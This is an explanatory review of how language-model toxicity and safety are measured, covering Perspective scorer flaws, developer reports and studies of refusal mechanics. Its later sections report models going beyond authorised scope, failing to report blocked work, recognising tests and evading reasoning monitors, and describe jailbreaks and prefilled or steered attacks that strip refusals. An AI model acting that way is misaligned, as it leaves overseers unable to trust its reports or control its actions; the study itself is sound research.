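Together, the strictest training filter and the output filter cut toxicity probability from 0.44 to 0.01 on non-toxic prompts and from 0.87 to 0.08 on toxic ones.

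They then took 300 continuations from each version and had at least three people judge whether each one added to the toxicity of its prompt. Very few continuations from the detoxified versions had high scores, so they included extra high-scoring ones and adjusted the averages to compensate.

Model versions with lower average Perspective scores generally got lower average toxicity ratings from people too, so the detoxification was real. Perspective's high scores for individual texts were much less reliable. Among continuations that it scored above 0.75, people found far fewer toxic than the scores suggested, and the gap grew as the detoxification got stronger. After the strongest measures, most of the texts that Perspective rated as likely toxic were false alarms. With the strictest training filter, 30.2% of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

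Human ratings are also an imperfect standard. The raters' agreement was 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, which is similar to the agreement found in other studies of toxic language.

Training on filtered text also had a cost. Welbl and colleagues measured each model's loss, which is higher the worse the model predicts a text. With the strictest filter, the model predicted general web text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. The damage was uneven:

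- The unfiltered model predicted sentences about female and male actors equally well (losses of 3.414 and 3.412). After filtering, it did worse on the women.
- Text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss of any ethnic group before filtering, and suffered the largest increase.
- Tweets in African American English were already harder to predict than tweets in White-aligned English (5.53 against 4.77), and filtering widened the gap.

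The last comparison could reflect what people tweet about as well as how they write. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) used non-toxic tweets that had equivalents in both dialects, which makes subject matter a less likely explanation. Welbl and colleagues describe their own findings as consistent with that paper.

A scorer that overrates the toxicity of documents by or about a group probably harms a model because filters based on it remove too many of those documents, leaving the model less to learn from. A test that uses the same scorer can't detect this harm because it measures only the toxicity of the model's output. Refusal training doesn't normally delete documents, so this particular harm may not carry over to chat models.

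Toxicity scores also differed from human ratings on dialect. With tweets as prompts, the unfiltered model had a toxicity probability of 0.72 for African American English and 0.59 for White-aligned English. Filtering reduced these to 0.22 and 0.14, which still looks like a clear gap. Human raters gave the filtered model's continuations average scores of 0.02 and 0.04, with standard errors of 0.03 and 0.04. These ratings show no sign of a gap, but 100 samples per group are too few to rule out a small one.

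### When a flawed scorer is good enough

Under certain conditions, a scorer can be wrong about many individual texts and still detect a large change. Simple arithmetic shows what those conditions are.

Let $p$ be the true share of toxic texts, $h$ the share of toxic texts that the scorer flags, and $f$ the share of harmless texts that it flags by mistake. The measured rate is then

$$m = ph + (1-p)f = f + p(h - f)$$

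Suppose the scorer catches 80% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones.

| True rate | Measured rate | Share of flagged texts that are toxic |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.6% | 91% |
| 2% | 3.6% | 45% |
| 0.2% | 2.2% | 7% |

When the true rate of toxic output falls from 20% to 2%, the measured rate drops clearly. A further fall to 0.2% is also tenfold, but it barely changes the measured rate because nearly everything the scorer still flags is a false alarm. Welbl and colleagues found this pattern, which can occur even if the scorer gets no worse.

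The comparison is fair only if the scorer's hit rate $h$ and false-alarm rate $f$ are about the same for both models. If one model writes about gay rights more often, or replies to abuse by quoting and condemning it, its $f$ will be higher. If a developer uses the scorer to choose training data, the model's remaining toxic output is more likely to be the kind the scorer misses, so $h$ falls and the measured improvement is larger than the real one. Hartmann and colleagues consider this circularity a general problem, since researchers have used Perspective to label data, filter it and then grade the resulting models. Welbl and colleagues addressed it by collecting human ratings, which confirmed the improvement.

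Scorer errors are very unlikely to explain the large difference in toxicity scores between a typical base model and a refusal-trained one, at least for openly rude text. A ranking of chat models that all score near zero is much weaker evidence of real differences between them.

A scorer that flags only 0.01% of a model's outputs can't be raising many false alarms on them, but it could still be missing many toxic ones. If it flags just one in 100 veiled insults, for example, 1% of the outputs could be veiled insults and the measured rate would still be 0.01%.

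### Old scores and new ones

The reply also holds only if the same version of the scorer scored both models' outputs. Jigsaw retrains Perspective without assigning version numbers and has told users that it can't announce every update. Pozzobon and colleagues measured the effect of retraining by rescoring old texts.

Gehman and colleagues had scored the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts by September 2020, and 21,744 of them counted as toxic. In a rescoring done by February 2023, only 11,676 did. About 10,000 prompts had gone from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 had gone the other way. The number of full sentences in the most toxic band fell from 25,000 to 5,228.

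Many of the changes in score were corrections. A sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the opening of a sentence about arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Some unusual spellings of swear words rose from about 0.2 to 0.9. The new scores were probably better on the whole, but they can't be compared with the old ones.

In April 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of all 37 models on the HELM leaderboard, which was about six months old. The toxic fraction changed for 13 models, and 24 changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved the most, from 35th place to 23rd, although its toxic fraction fell only from 0.107 to 0.090. Many models had scores close to that range, so a small change moved it past a dozen of them. The models with the lowest toxicity hardly moved.

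Drift can also make a new method look better than it is. Researchers often score their own outputs with the current version of the scorer and copy the results for older methods from earlier papers. Rescoring usually lowers the numbers, so the older methods look more toxic than they would if they were rescored too. The effect can be large even within months. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of UDDIA, a detoxification method from late 2022, its expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.332 to 0.236.

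"On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research" recommends rescoring every text before comparing results, and publishing the outputs with the date of scoring. For leaderboards, it suggests rescoring a fixed set of texts whenever a new model is added. If those scores have changed, all the older models need rescoring too.

### What the closure means

From January 2027 researchers will no longer be able to use Perspective to rescore outputs and check published averages. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives falling demand for a standalone tool as a reason and offers no direct help with moving to another. To compare a new model with an old one, researchers will have to score both models' outputs with a new tool. If a company has withdrawn the old model, this will only be possible if someone kept its outputs.

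Between 22 May and 28 August 2026, Hartmann and colleagues used Perspective to score 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, including RealToxicityPrompts and PolygloToxicityPrompts, and published the scores with dates and identifiers. Researchers can use these scores to measure how closely a replacement agrees with the last version of Perspective. The archive has no scores for outputs that nobody had submitted, and Hartmann and colleagues advise against using it as a standard for new evaluations.

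They also reviewed the main alternatives and found none that is both properly versioned and clear about what it measures:

- Detoxify is open, so a researcher can keep a fixed copy. But it learned from Jigsaw's public competition data and has similar faults. Its makers warn that it tends to rate swearing as toxic whatever the author's intent.
- OpenAI's moderation service is free and sorts text into 13 fixed categories. OpenAI can change the model behind it, as Jigsaw did with Perspective.
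- Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are language models that classify text according to a written policy. Anyone can download and keep them, but the result depends on the policy, and researchers don't always record its exact wording.

For now, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or open classifiers with a fixed version and published settings. In the longer run, they want research institutions to build and jointly fund a successor, though they haven't built one or estimated its cost. Their ten requirements for it include separate validation for each language, information about the speaker and the conversation, and a score that shows how much human raters agree. Such a scorer would address many of the faults above, but it would need more personal data about the people who write and rate the texts.

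### Toxicity scorers and safety classifiers

Of these alternatives, researchers have compared only Llama Guard with Perspective on a large set of model outputs. Llama Guard is designed to detect safety risks in general, so its criteria cover much more than rudeness. Jain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.78 between the two scores on English text, which means they share about 61% of their variance.

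Jain and colleagues inferred each tool's strengths (open abuse for Perspective, subtler dangers for Llama Guard) from the texts where the scores differed most. They had no human labels to show which tool was right, and these extreme cases may not be typical. Jigsaw partly funded the research. The version of Llama Guard in the study worked only in English, whereas Perspective covered all 17 languages of the benchmark.

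Replacing Perspective with Llama Guard in an existing benchmark would change what the benchmark measures. A model that swears harmlessly might score better, and one that politely explains how to commit a crime might score worse, though neither model had changed. Scoring the same outputs with both tools would show how much of a difference in scores is due to the switch. Jigsaw stopped accepting new Perspective users in February 2026, but researchers who already have access can run this comparison until 31 December.

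## What developers' own reports show

Most of the well-known toxicity scores come from developers' reports on their new models. These reports usually cover other properties too, so they show what else changed when toxicity fell, although in one early case it hardly fell.

### InstructGPT

OpenAI made InstructGPT from GPT-3 in 2022, using supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's researchers gave both models 5,000 fragments from RealToxicityPrompts and averaged the Perspective scores of the outputs. They chose the fragments so that mild and highly toxic ones were about equally common, which raises all the scores. They ran the test with no instruction, with an instruction to be respectful, and with an instruction to be biased.

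| Largest version of each model | No instruction | Respectful instruction | Biased instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.231 | 0.233 | 0.285 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.211 | 0.199 | 0.256 |
| InstructGPT | 0.234 | 0.196 | 0.400 |

Without an instruction, InstructGPT was as toxic as GPT-3. The respectful instruction lowered InstructGPT's toxicity score by 0.038, and the biased instruction raised it by 0.166. The respectful instruction had no effect on GPT-3, and the biased one had much less effect than it had on InstructGPT. RLHF had made InstructGPT better at following instructions, whether they reduced toxicity or increased it. Human raters judged outputs for 1,729 of the prompts, with and without the respectful instruction, and also found InstructGPT less toxic than GPT-3 only when the instruction was included.

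The likely reason is that OpenAI put helpfulness first during training, even when a request might be harmful, although it had screened its labellers for their ability to spot harmful text. It left for later work the question of when a model should refuse. InstructGPT is a useful comparison because it had a lot of preference training and very little refusal training. Its score suggests that preference training doesn't by itself make a model less toxic on this test, and that the near-zero scores of later models depend on data that specifically penalises harmful text.

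The version with only supervised fine-tuning produced the least toxic outputs when given no instruction, but raters liked its outputs least and judged them the worst continuations of the prompts. OpenAI suspected that many were very short or broken.

The respectful instruction had a different effect on bias. OpenAI used two sets of paired sentences, such as a stereotype about one group and the same sentence about another. It measured how evenly the model divided its probability between the two sentences using entropy, which is 1 bit for an even split and 0 when one sentence gets all the probability. On CrowS-Pairs, one of the two sets, GPT-3 and InstructGPT had almost the same entropy without an instruction (0.410 and 0.413). With the respectful instruction, InstructGPT's entropy fell to 0.243. For a single pair, that is roughly a shift from a 92-to-8 preference to a 96-to-4 one.

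By this measure, the instruction that made InstructGPT less toxic also made it more biased. But the measure ignores which sentence the model rates as more likely, so a model that always rated the fairer sentence as much more likely would score as highly biased. OpenAI thought the instruction made the model more certain in general, whether or not its choices were stereotyped. The result doesn't show that bias improved along with toxicity, and it is only weak evidence that bias got worse.

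InstructGPT's training made the model more truthful but did not change its default toxicity. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. According to an automatic grader, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 25% for GPT-3 to 69% for InstructGPT. Human raters also found an improvement, which OpenAI described as small but significant.

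TruthfulQA also shows how a benchmark can account for models that decline to answer, by measuring whether answers are informative as well as true. In one version of the test, OpenAI told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were completely certain. Of the largest supervised-only model's answers, 85% were true, but only 21% were both true and informative. Judged on truth alone, it would have looked like one of the most honest models in the study. A toxicity score has no second measure like this, so it doesn't show whether a model mostly refuses.

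### Llama 2 and GPT-4

Toxicity fell much more in 2023. Touvron and colleagues reported that the 70-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 produced toxic text 24.60% of the time on ToxiGen, compared with 0.01% for the chat version. The share of TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative rose from 50.18% for the base version to 64.14% for the chat version.

Fine-tuning removed more than 99.9% of the toxic outputs on ToxiGen but only about 28% of the untrue or uninformative answers on TruthfulQA. Over a third of the chat model's TruthfulQA answers still had one of these faults. Someone who knew only the ToxiGen score could have guessed that TruthfulQA results improved too, but not how many bad answers remained.

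Meta also had people judge its models' answers to about 2,000 prompts written to provoke unsafe replies, some spread over several turns of conversation. Llama 2-Chat did well against other open models and about as well as some closed ones. Touvron and colleagues warned that the comparison probably favoured their own models because the raters used content standards that suited those models. Developers often judge answers in their safety tests by rules close to those they used in training, which gives their own models an advantage over models trained on other rules.

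OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how such rules enter training. Besides ordinary RLHF, OpenAI used GPT-4 itself to classify answers. Given a prompt, an answer and a written rubric, GPT-4 put the answer into one of four classes: a refusal in the right style, an evasive or rambling refusal, disallowed content, or a safe answer. OpenAI rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and for answering a set of requests known to be harmless. An early version of GPT-4 refused to tell a user where to find cheap cigarettes. A later version added a remark about health and then suggested discount shops and duty-free stores.

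The report compares the finished model with GPT-3.5:

- On RealToxicityPrompts, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time and GPT-3.5 6.48%.
- GPT-4 was 82% less likely to respond to requests for disallowed content.
- On sensitive requests, for example about medical problems or self-harm, it followed OpenAI's policies 29% more often.
- On OpenAI's internal tests of factual accuracy, which use questions designed to be difficult, it scored 19 percentage points higher.

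On TruthfulQA, the base version of GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and most of the gain came with RLHF. OpenAI hadn't checked whether its RLHF data contained TruthfulQA questions, so some of this gain could come from memorisation. But InstructGPT and Llama 2 both improved on the benchmark too, which makes a real effect more likely.

Training after the base stage made GPT-4 better at one part of honesty, giving correct answers, but worse at another, calibration. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. On multiple-choice questions, the base version of GPT-4 was very well calibrated, but the later training damaged this considerably. This made the model's confidence a less reliable guide to which answers users should trust.

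OpenAI also acknowledged that users could still get GPT-4 to break its content rules with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusal training. It recommended monitoring for abuse as an additional protection.

### Why the falls in toxicity matter

The toxicity results still matter. Base models produced abusive text without much provocation. GPT-3 did so at least once in 25 attempts for half of the non-toxic prompts that Gehman and colleagues gave it, and a company could hardly have offered such a model to the public as a general assistant. With Llama 2, Meta reduced toxic text from about one output in four to one in 10,000, which solved most of the practical problem.

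Different companies also got similar results with different tests. OpenAI compared two chat models on RealToxicityPrompts, and Meta compared a base model with its chat version on ToxiGen, using a classifier trained on that dataset. A quirk of one scorer or one set of prompts couldn't easily explain both results. In both reports, the less toxic model also scored better on TruthfulQA.

The popular comparison of GPT-4's 0.73% with GPT-3's 50% exaggerates the progress, because the GPT-3 figure counts prompts with at least one toxic continuation out of 25, while OpenAI's figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 seem to count single outputs. Under the older rule, GPT-3.5's 6.48% could be as high as 81%, and GPT-4's 0.73% as high as 17%. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is a much fairer comparison, assuming that OpenAI ran both models in the same way. OpenAI's report gives the two figures in a single sentence,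 without the number of prompts or outputs.

### What a score of zero can support

Suppose a model writes $n$ independent replies and none of them is toxic. If its true rate of toxic replies is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the rate at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

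With 1,000 clean replies, the upper bound on the rate of toxic replies is about 0.3%. At that rate, a service with a billion uses would produce 3 million toxic replies.

| Replies without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3,000 |

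The bound is the highest rate that fits the result reasonably well, and the true rate may be far lower or even zero. But to show that a billion uses will produce fewer than 1,000 toxic replies, a developer needs about 3 million test replies, none of them toxic. A program can score that many, but having people do it would be far too expensive. Even a small score above zero can matter at this scale. If Llama 2-Chat's 0.01% rate held across a billion uses, the model would produce 100,000 toxic replies.

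The calculation also depends on three assumptions, and each can fail.

For the bound to hold, the replies have to be independent. A benchmark with 25 replies to each of 1,000 prompts has 25,000 replies, but replies to the same prompt tend to be similar. If a model always refuses a certain prompt, a second refusal adds almost no information. In the worst case, the 25,000 replies provide no more information than 1,000 would, and the bound stays at 0.3%.

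The bound of $3/n$ holds only if the scorer detects every toxic reply. If it detects a share $h$ of them, the bound becomes $3/(nh)$. For 1,000 replies, a scorer that detects 80% of toxic replies raises the bound only slightly, from 0.3% to about 0.4%, but if it detects only one veiled insult in 100, the bound for veiled insults is 30%.

The test prompts also have to resemble real ones, and this assumption is the hardest to check. Say a share $q$ of real uses is of a kind that the test leaves out. The failure rate in use is then

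$$p_{\text{use}} = (1-q)\,p_{\text{test}} + q\,p_{\text{other}}$$

For instance, if 1% of real uses are long role-playing conversations and the model turns abusive in 20% of them, these conversations alone produce 2 million failures in a billion uses. Adding more prompts of the old kind would make $p_{\text{test}}$ more precise but would not measure the second term.

The mismatch can also make the score overstate the danger, since web fragments tend to draw out more toxic text than real users' prompts do. How far the score is off, and in which direction, depends on the use being considered, and a benchmark with only one type of prompt can't determine that.

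### From fragments to harmful requests

The reports on GPT-4 and Llama 2 both presented a toxicity score as one of their main safety results. Google's *Gemini* (December 2023) still cites RealToxicityPrompts. In the 2026 system cards, the safety reports developers publish with their models, tests using harmful requests have largely replaced toxicity scores as a main safety result.

OpenAI describes its newer tests on a web page called its evaluations hub. It uses a standard set of prompts to check whether a model produces disallowed content and whether it refuses harmless requests. OpenAI also wrote a set of harder "challenge" prompts to measure further progress, which suggests that the standard set no longer separated good models from better ones. An automatic grader checks each answer for unsafe content.

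These tests still grade only the content of an answer, so developers test other properties separately. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate headings for challenging prompts, jailbreaks, hallucinations, obeying restrictions and deceiving users. One Anthropic system card has separate tests for harmful requests, harmless requests and bias, and chapters on honesty and on the safety of models that act through tools.

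Anthropic's recent models differ little on the basic content tests. According to its system card, Claude Opus 5 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, with high rates of harmless answers to single harmful requests and one of the lowest rates of needless refusal among recent models. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 also performed similarly to its earlier models on requests covered by its usage policy. Sonnet 5 differed more clearly in longer conversations, where it tended to raise concerns about a user's aim earlier than Claude Sonnet 4.6 had. Anthropic had also updated its multi-turn tests to keep up with new kinds of attack.

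High and nearly identical results from one model to the next suggest that at least the tests of single requests are saturated. But a newer and more capable model isn't automatically better, even on the properties that developers have worked on longest. Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1's results on its standard safety tests as mixed compared with those of Claude Mythos 5.

### Three versions of Astra

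GPT-6 Astra, the first of OpenAI's autumn 2026 releases, came out on 3 September. In its safety overview, OpenAI reported that Astra responded more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to difficult requests taken from real use and from people hired to provoke it. Astra also refused fewer harmless requests. On a set of jailbreaks that ask for forbidden help with hacking, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of the time and Sol 59%. Tests with scores like these can still clearly distinguish between models, which the older tests no longer can.

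Astra also improved on a test of behaviour during tasks. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when its task is difficult or impossible. Sol did so 48% of the time when tested without the safeguards in the finished product, and Astra never did. The fact that refusals and behaviour during tasks improved in the same model supports the view that a developer who works hard on safety tends to improve several properties together.

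Even 20 trials without a failure would be enough to show that Astra had improved on this test, because the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 14%, far below 48%. The model may not account for all of the improvement, because OpenAI states that Sol ran without production safeguards and doesn't make clear whether Astra did. A 0% failure rate also doesn't mean that Astra will always stay within its authority. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The same update clarified which of the alignment tests OpenAI had built after training, which matters because good results on situations close to the training data are much weaker evidence of how a model will behave in new ones.

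The improvement didn't carry over to the next version. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October for ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not do so because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the new model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One concerned staying within authorised scope, and the other concerned how the model reported the actions it had taken (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

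Both problems concern what a model does during a task and how it accounts for it afterwards. Neither a toxicity benchmark nor a test for disallowed content in answers can detect them. OpenAI considered such failures serious enough to cancel a major release. The case doesn't prove that GPT-6.1 Astra refused harmful requests well despite having these problems, because it may or may not have been good at refusing. A good result can also go out of date quickly, as OpenAI had published the 0% figure for GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier.

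In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that both scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex made these omissions much less common, though the models may behave differently in products that lack those instructions.

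Suppose a user asks for a summary of five contracts, one of the files is missing, and the model summarises the other four without mentioning it. The reply is polite and breaks no content policy, so someone has to compare it with what happened during the task to find the omission. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) therefore has a separate section on "blocker deception".

OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The first finding undermines the most important assumption behind the 3/n calculation, that test prompts represent real ones. If a model can tell a test from real use and behaves better in the test, that assumption fails even when the prompts are copied word for word from real conversations. More clean replies would then lower the calculated bound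 without making it more reliable for real use.

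## Training experiments and studies of the model's internals

Developers' reports record how a model behaved before and after training. To find out what the training changed, researchers train models themselves under controlled conditions or examine the models' weights and activations. This work usually requires access to the weights, so most of the evidence comes from open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial models.

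### Why refusal is easy to learn

Suppose a developer trains a model on the four prompts below. The rewards are invented.

| Prompt | Does what the user asks | "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." | Helps in a safe way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a scam email | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Write a message to humiliate a classmate | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Find this stranger's home address | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Write a reminder about an unpaid invoice | 1 | 0 | 1 |

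Safe help scores highest on every prompt, but each prompt needs a different reply, such as how to recognise a scam, settle a quarrel or reach someone through a lawyer, and the model can get it wrong. If one attempt in five lets something harmful through and scores 0, attempts at safe help average 0.8 on the harmful prompts, less than the 0.9 for the stock refusal. Refusing remains the better choice on those prompts until more than 90% of the model's attempts succeed.

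To get the 0.9, the model only has to distinguish the first three prompts from the fourth and then start its reply the same way every time. It doesn't have to become more accurate or less inclined to flatter.

Real chat models do begin refusals with stock phrases. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave two models 330 harmful instructions. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat started 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a chat version of Google's Gemma started 96.7% with "I am unable".

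### Shallow alignment

Qi and colleagues argue that current safety training mainly changes the first few words of a reply, and they call this shallow alignment. To measure it, they compared chat models with their base models one token at a time. They paired each of the 330 instructions with a harmful answer from a modified GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. Both models then received the instruction $x$ and the answer up to token $k-1$, and each gave a probability for every possible token $v$ in position $k$. The difference between the two sets of probabilities is their KL divergence:

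$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\log \frac{\pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

The KL divergence between the chat model and the base model is 0 if they make the same predictions. If the chat model gives the word "I" a probability of 0.9 and the base model gives it 0.01, that word adds about 4.05 to the sum. With probabilities of 0.30 and 0.25, it would add only 0.05.

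For both Llama and Gemma, the chat model's predictions diverged from the base model's much more at the first few tokens of a harmful answer than later on, when the two models' predictions were similar.

In a reverse version of the test, Qi and colleagues made base models, which had no safety training, start their replies with a refusal, and counted how many of the finished replies were harmful.

| Start of the reply | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
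|---|---|---|
| No fixed start | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The chat versions scored 0% and 2.1% without the five words, so adding them made a base model almost as safe on this benchmark as a chat model. Base models have learned from ordinary text that someone who starts by declining usually continues to decline.

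Training doesn't penalise this shortcut. People who write example answers don't start by helping with a crime and then stop halfway. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal gets no feedback on what it would write after a different opening. The protection therefore depends heavily on the opening. When Qi and colleagues gave chat models longer and longer openings of a harmful answer, the share of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50%.

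Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, trace the effect to the training loss. In a simplified version of their argument, the loss on one token of a refusal is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. Training pushes the model towards the token with strength $1-p$. If the base model gives "I" a probability of 0.01 at the start of a reply, the push is 0.99. If it gives "request" a probability of 0.95 after "I cannot fulfill your", the push is only 0.05. The model learns little from the later words because the base model can already finish a refusal.

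Their measurements only partly support this. In two Llama base models, the average probability of the next word rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off around 0.5. Their proof assumes a value close to 1. At 0.5 the push is still half its maximum, so something else probably contributes. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) suggests that the training signal gets weaker at later positions.

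Training can make alignment less shallow. Qi and colleagues trained models on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. This made the models differ from their base versions further into a reply, and often made them more robust to attacks. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that first writes an assessment of the request, where the changes from training spread across the assessment and peak near the point of decision. OpenAI also trained o1 and o3 to reason about content policy before answering, so the 2024 results from models that answer immediately may not apply to them.

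The evidence also concerns refusals rather than safety in general. *EvalSafetyGap* points out that finding a separate refusal mechanism in some models doesn't show that their safety as a whole is an added filter.

Shallow alignment probably affects toxicity benchmarks too, although Qi and colleagues didn't test this. RealToxicityPrompts scores continuations of up to 20 tokens, which would cover only the first 6% of a 325-token refusal that Qi and colleagues quote from Llama 2-Chat. If chat models respond to fragments of web text as they do to harmful instructions, the benchmark mainly measures the part of the reply that training changed most. It would also miss a reply that starts politely and turns abusive in the second paragraph.

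### How training makes text less toxic

A model can also lower its toxicity score by writing milder continuations instead of refusing. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) studied how DPO does this in GPT-2 medium, an old base model with 355 million parameters.

GPT-2 medium represents each token as a list of 1,024 numbers, $x$, which passes through 24 layers. Each layer adds something to the list. Part of the addition comes from a block of 4,096 neurons called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP:

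$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{4096} m_i\, v_i, \qquad m_i = f(x \cdot k_i)$$

The vector $k_i$ determines which inputs activate neuron $i$, and $m_i$ is how strongly the neuron responds. The neuron then adds the vector $v_i$, which makes some words more likely and others less likely.

To find the neurons that promote toxic words, Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's internal activity. They picked the 128 neurons whose vectors $v_i$ were closest in direction to the classifier's. Several of these neurons promote swear words. One promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and another "losers" and "filthy". Subtracting just one of these vectors from the last layer's activity lowered average toxicity from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199 prompts known to draw out very toxic text, so the neurons contribute to the toxicity of the model's output.

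The DPO training used 24,576 pairs of continuations of Wikipedia text, with the ordinary continuation preferred and the toxic one rejected. Average toxicity fell to 0.208, with little damage to the quality of the text. The trained model continued "You are such a piece of" with "work". Because the preferred continuations were ordinary text rather than refusals, the study tests training to reduce toxicity and doesn't cover refusal training.

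DPO hardly changed the weights. Every part of the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. The toxic $v_i$ were still there, but the neurons responded less strongly because many tiny changes elsewhere had shifted $x$ away from the inputs that activate them. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO bypasses the ability to write toxic text without removing it. Their stronger evidence is that they could easily reactivate the neurons and make the model toxic again. Similar weights alone wouldn't prove the conclusion, since small changes can add up.

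*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), which Lee co-wrote, later revised part of this account. The team repeated the DPO training on four base models. They then went back to each model as it was before DPO and set only the 256 most toxic neurons to their post-DPO activity levels. If these neurons explained the effect of training, toxicity should have fallen almost as far as it did with DPO.

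| | Before training | After DPO | Only toxic neurons changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 |

The toxic neurons accounted for 24% of the improvement in GPT-2 medium but only about 3% in Llama. The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. After DPO, roughly half of them pushed less towards toxic text and the other half slightly more, for a net reduction. Yang and colleagues then sorted the neurons that pushed less into four groups. Copying the changes in all four groups into the pre-DPO models lowered toxicity to between 0.138 and 0.278, about as far as DPO had.

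The later study therefore confirms that training a model to be less toxic barely changes its weights, but it does not confirm that this training works mainly by making a few toxic neurons less active. The evidence comes from models of at most 8 billion parameters that were trained only to be less toxic. Commercial chat models get much more varied training, which might change them more.

### The refusal direction

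In chat models that do refuse, a simple internal pattern has a large effect. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found a pattern of internal activity, the refusal direction, that separates harmful requests from harmless ones on average.

The pattern controls refusals as well as tracking them. When Arditi and colleagues strengthened it, the models refused harmless requests. When they suppressed it, the models refused far fewer harmful requests and kept most of their other abilities. The models are now old, but the finding held across five model families and a wide range of sizes, so it is stronger than most evidence from model internals.

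A model's stated reason for refusing can also reveal little about the actual cause. Gemma 7B normally lists three health benefits of yoga when asked. In one example, researchers strengthened the refusal direction, and the model declined, saying that yoga could be dangerous without proper guidance. It gave this plausible safety reason even though the researchers' intervention had caused the refusal.

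A single direction turned out to be too simple a description of refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal in three chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. These included refusals of requests involving crime or hate speech, as well as replies to incomplete questions or to requests the model couldn't carry out. The directions for different kinds were clearly distinct, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Yet strengthening any of them had almost the same effect. The models refused more harmful requests and more harmless ones, in about the same proportion. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model worded its refusal.

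Suppressing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the models still declined about 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. Joad and colleagues describe a shared core of refusal features, plus more specialised features for particular styles and subjects. This fits Stewart and colleagues' finding that several numbers per model predict refusals better than one.

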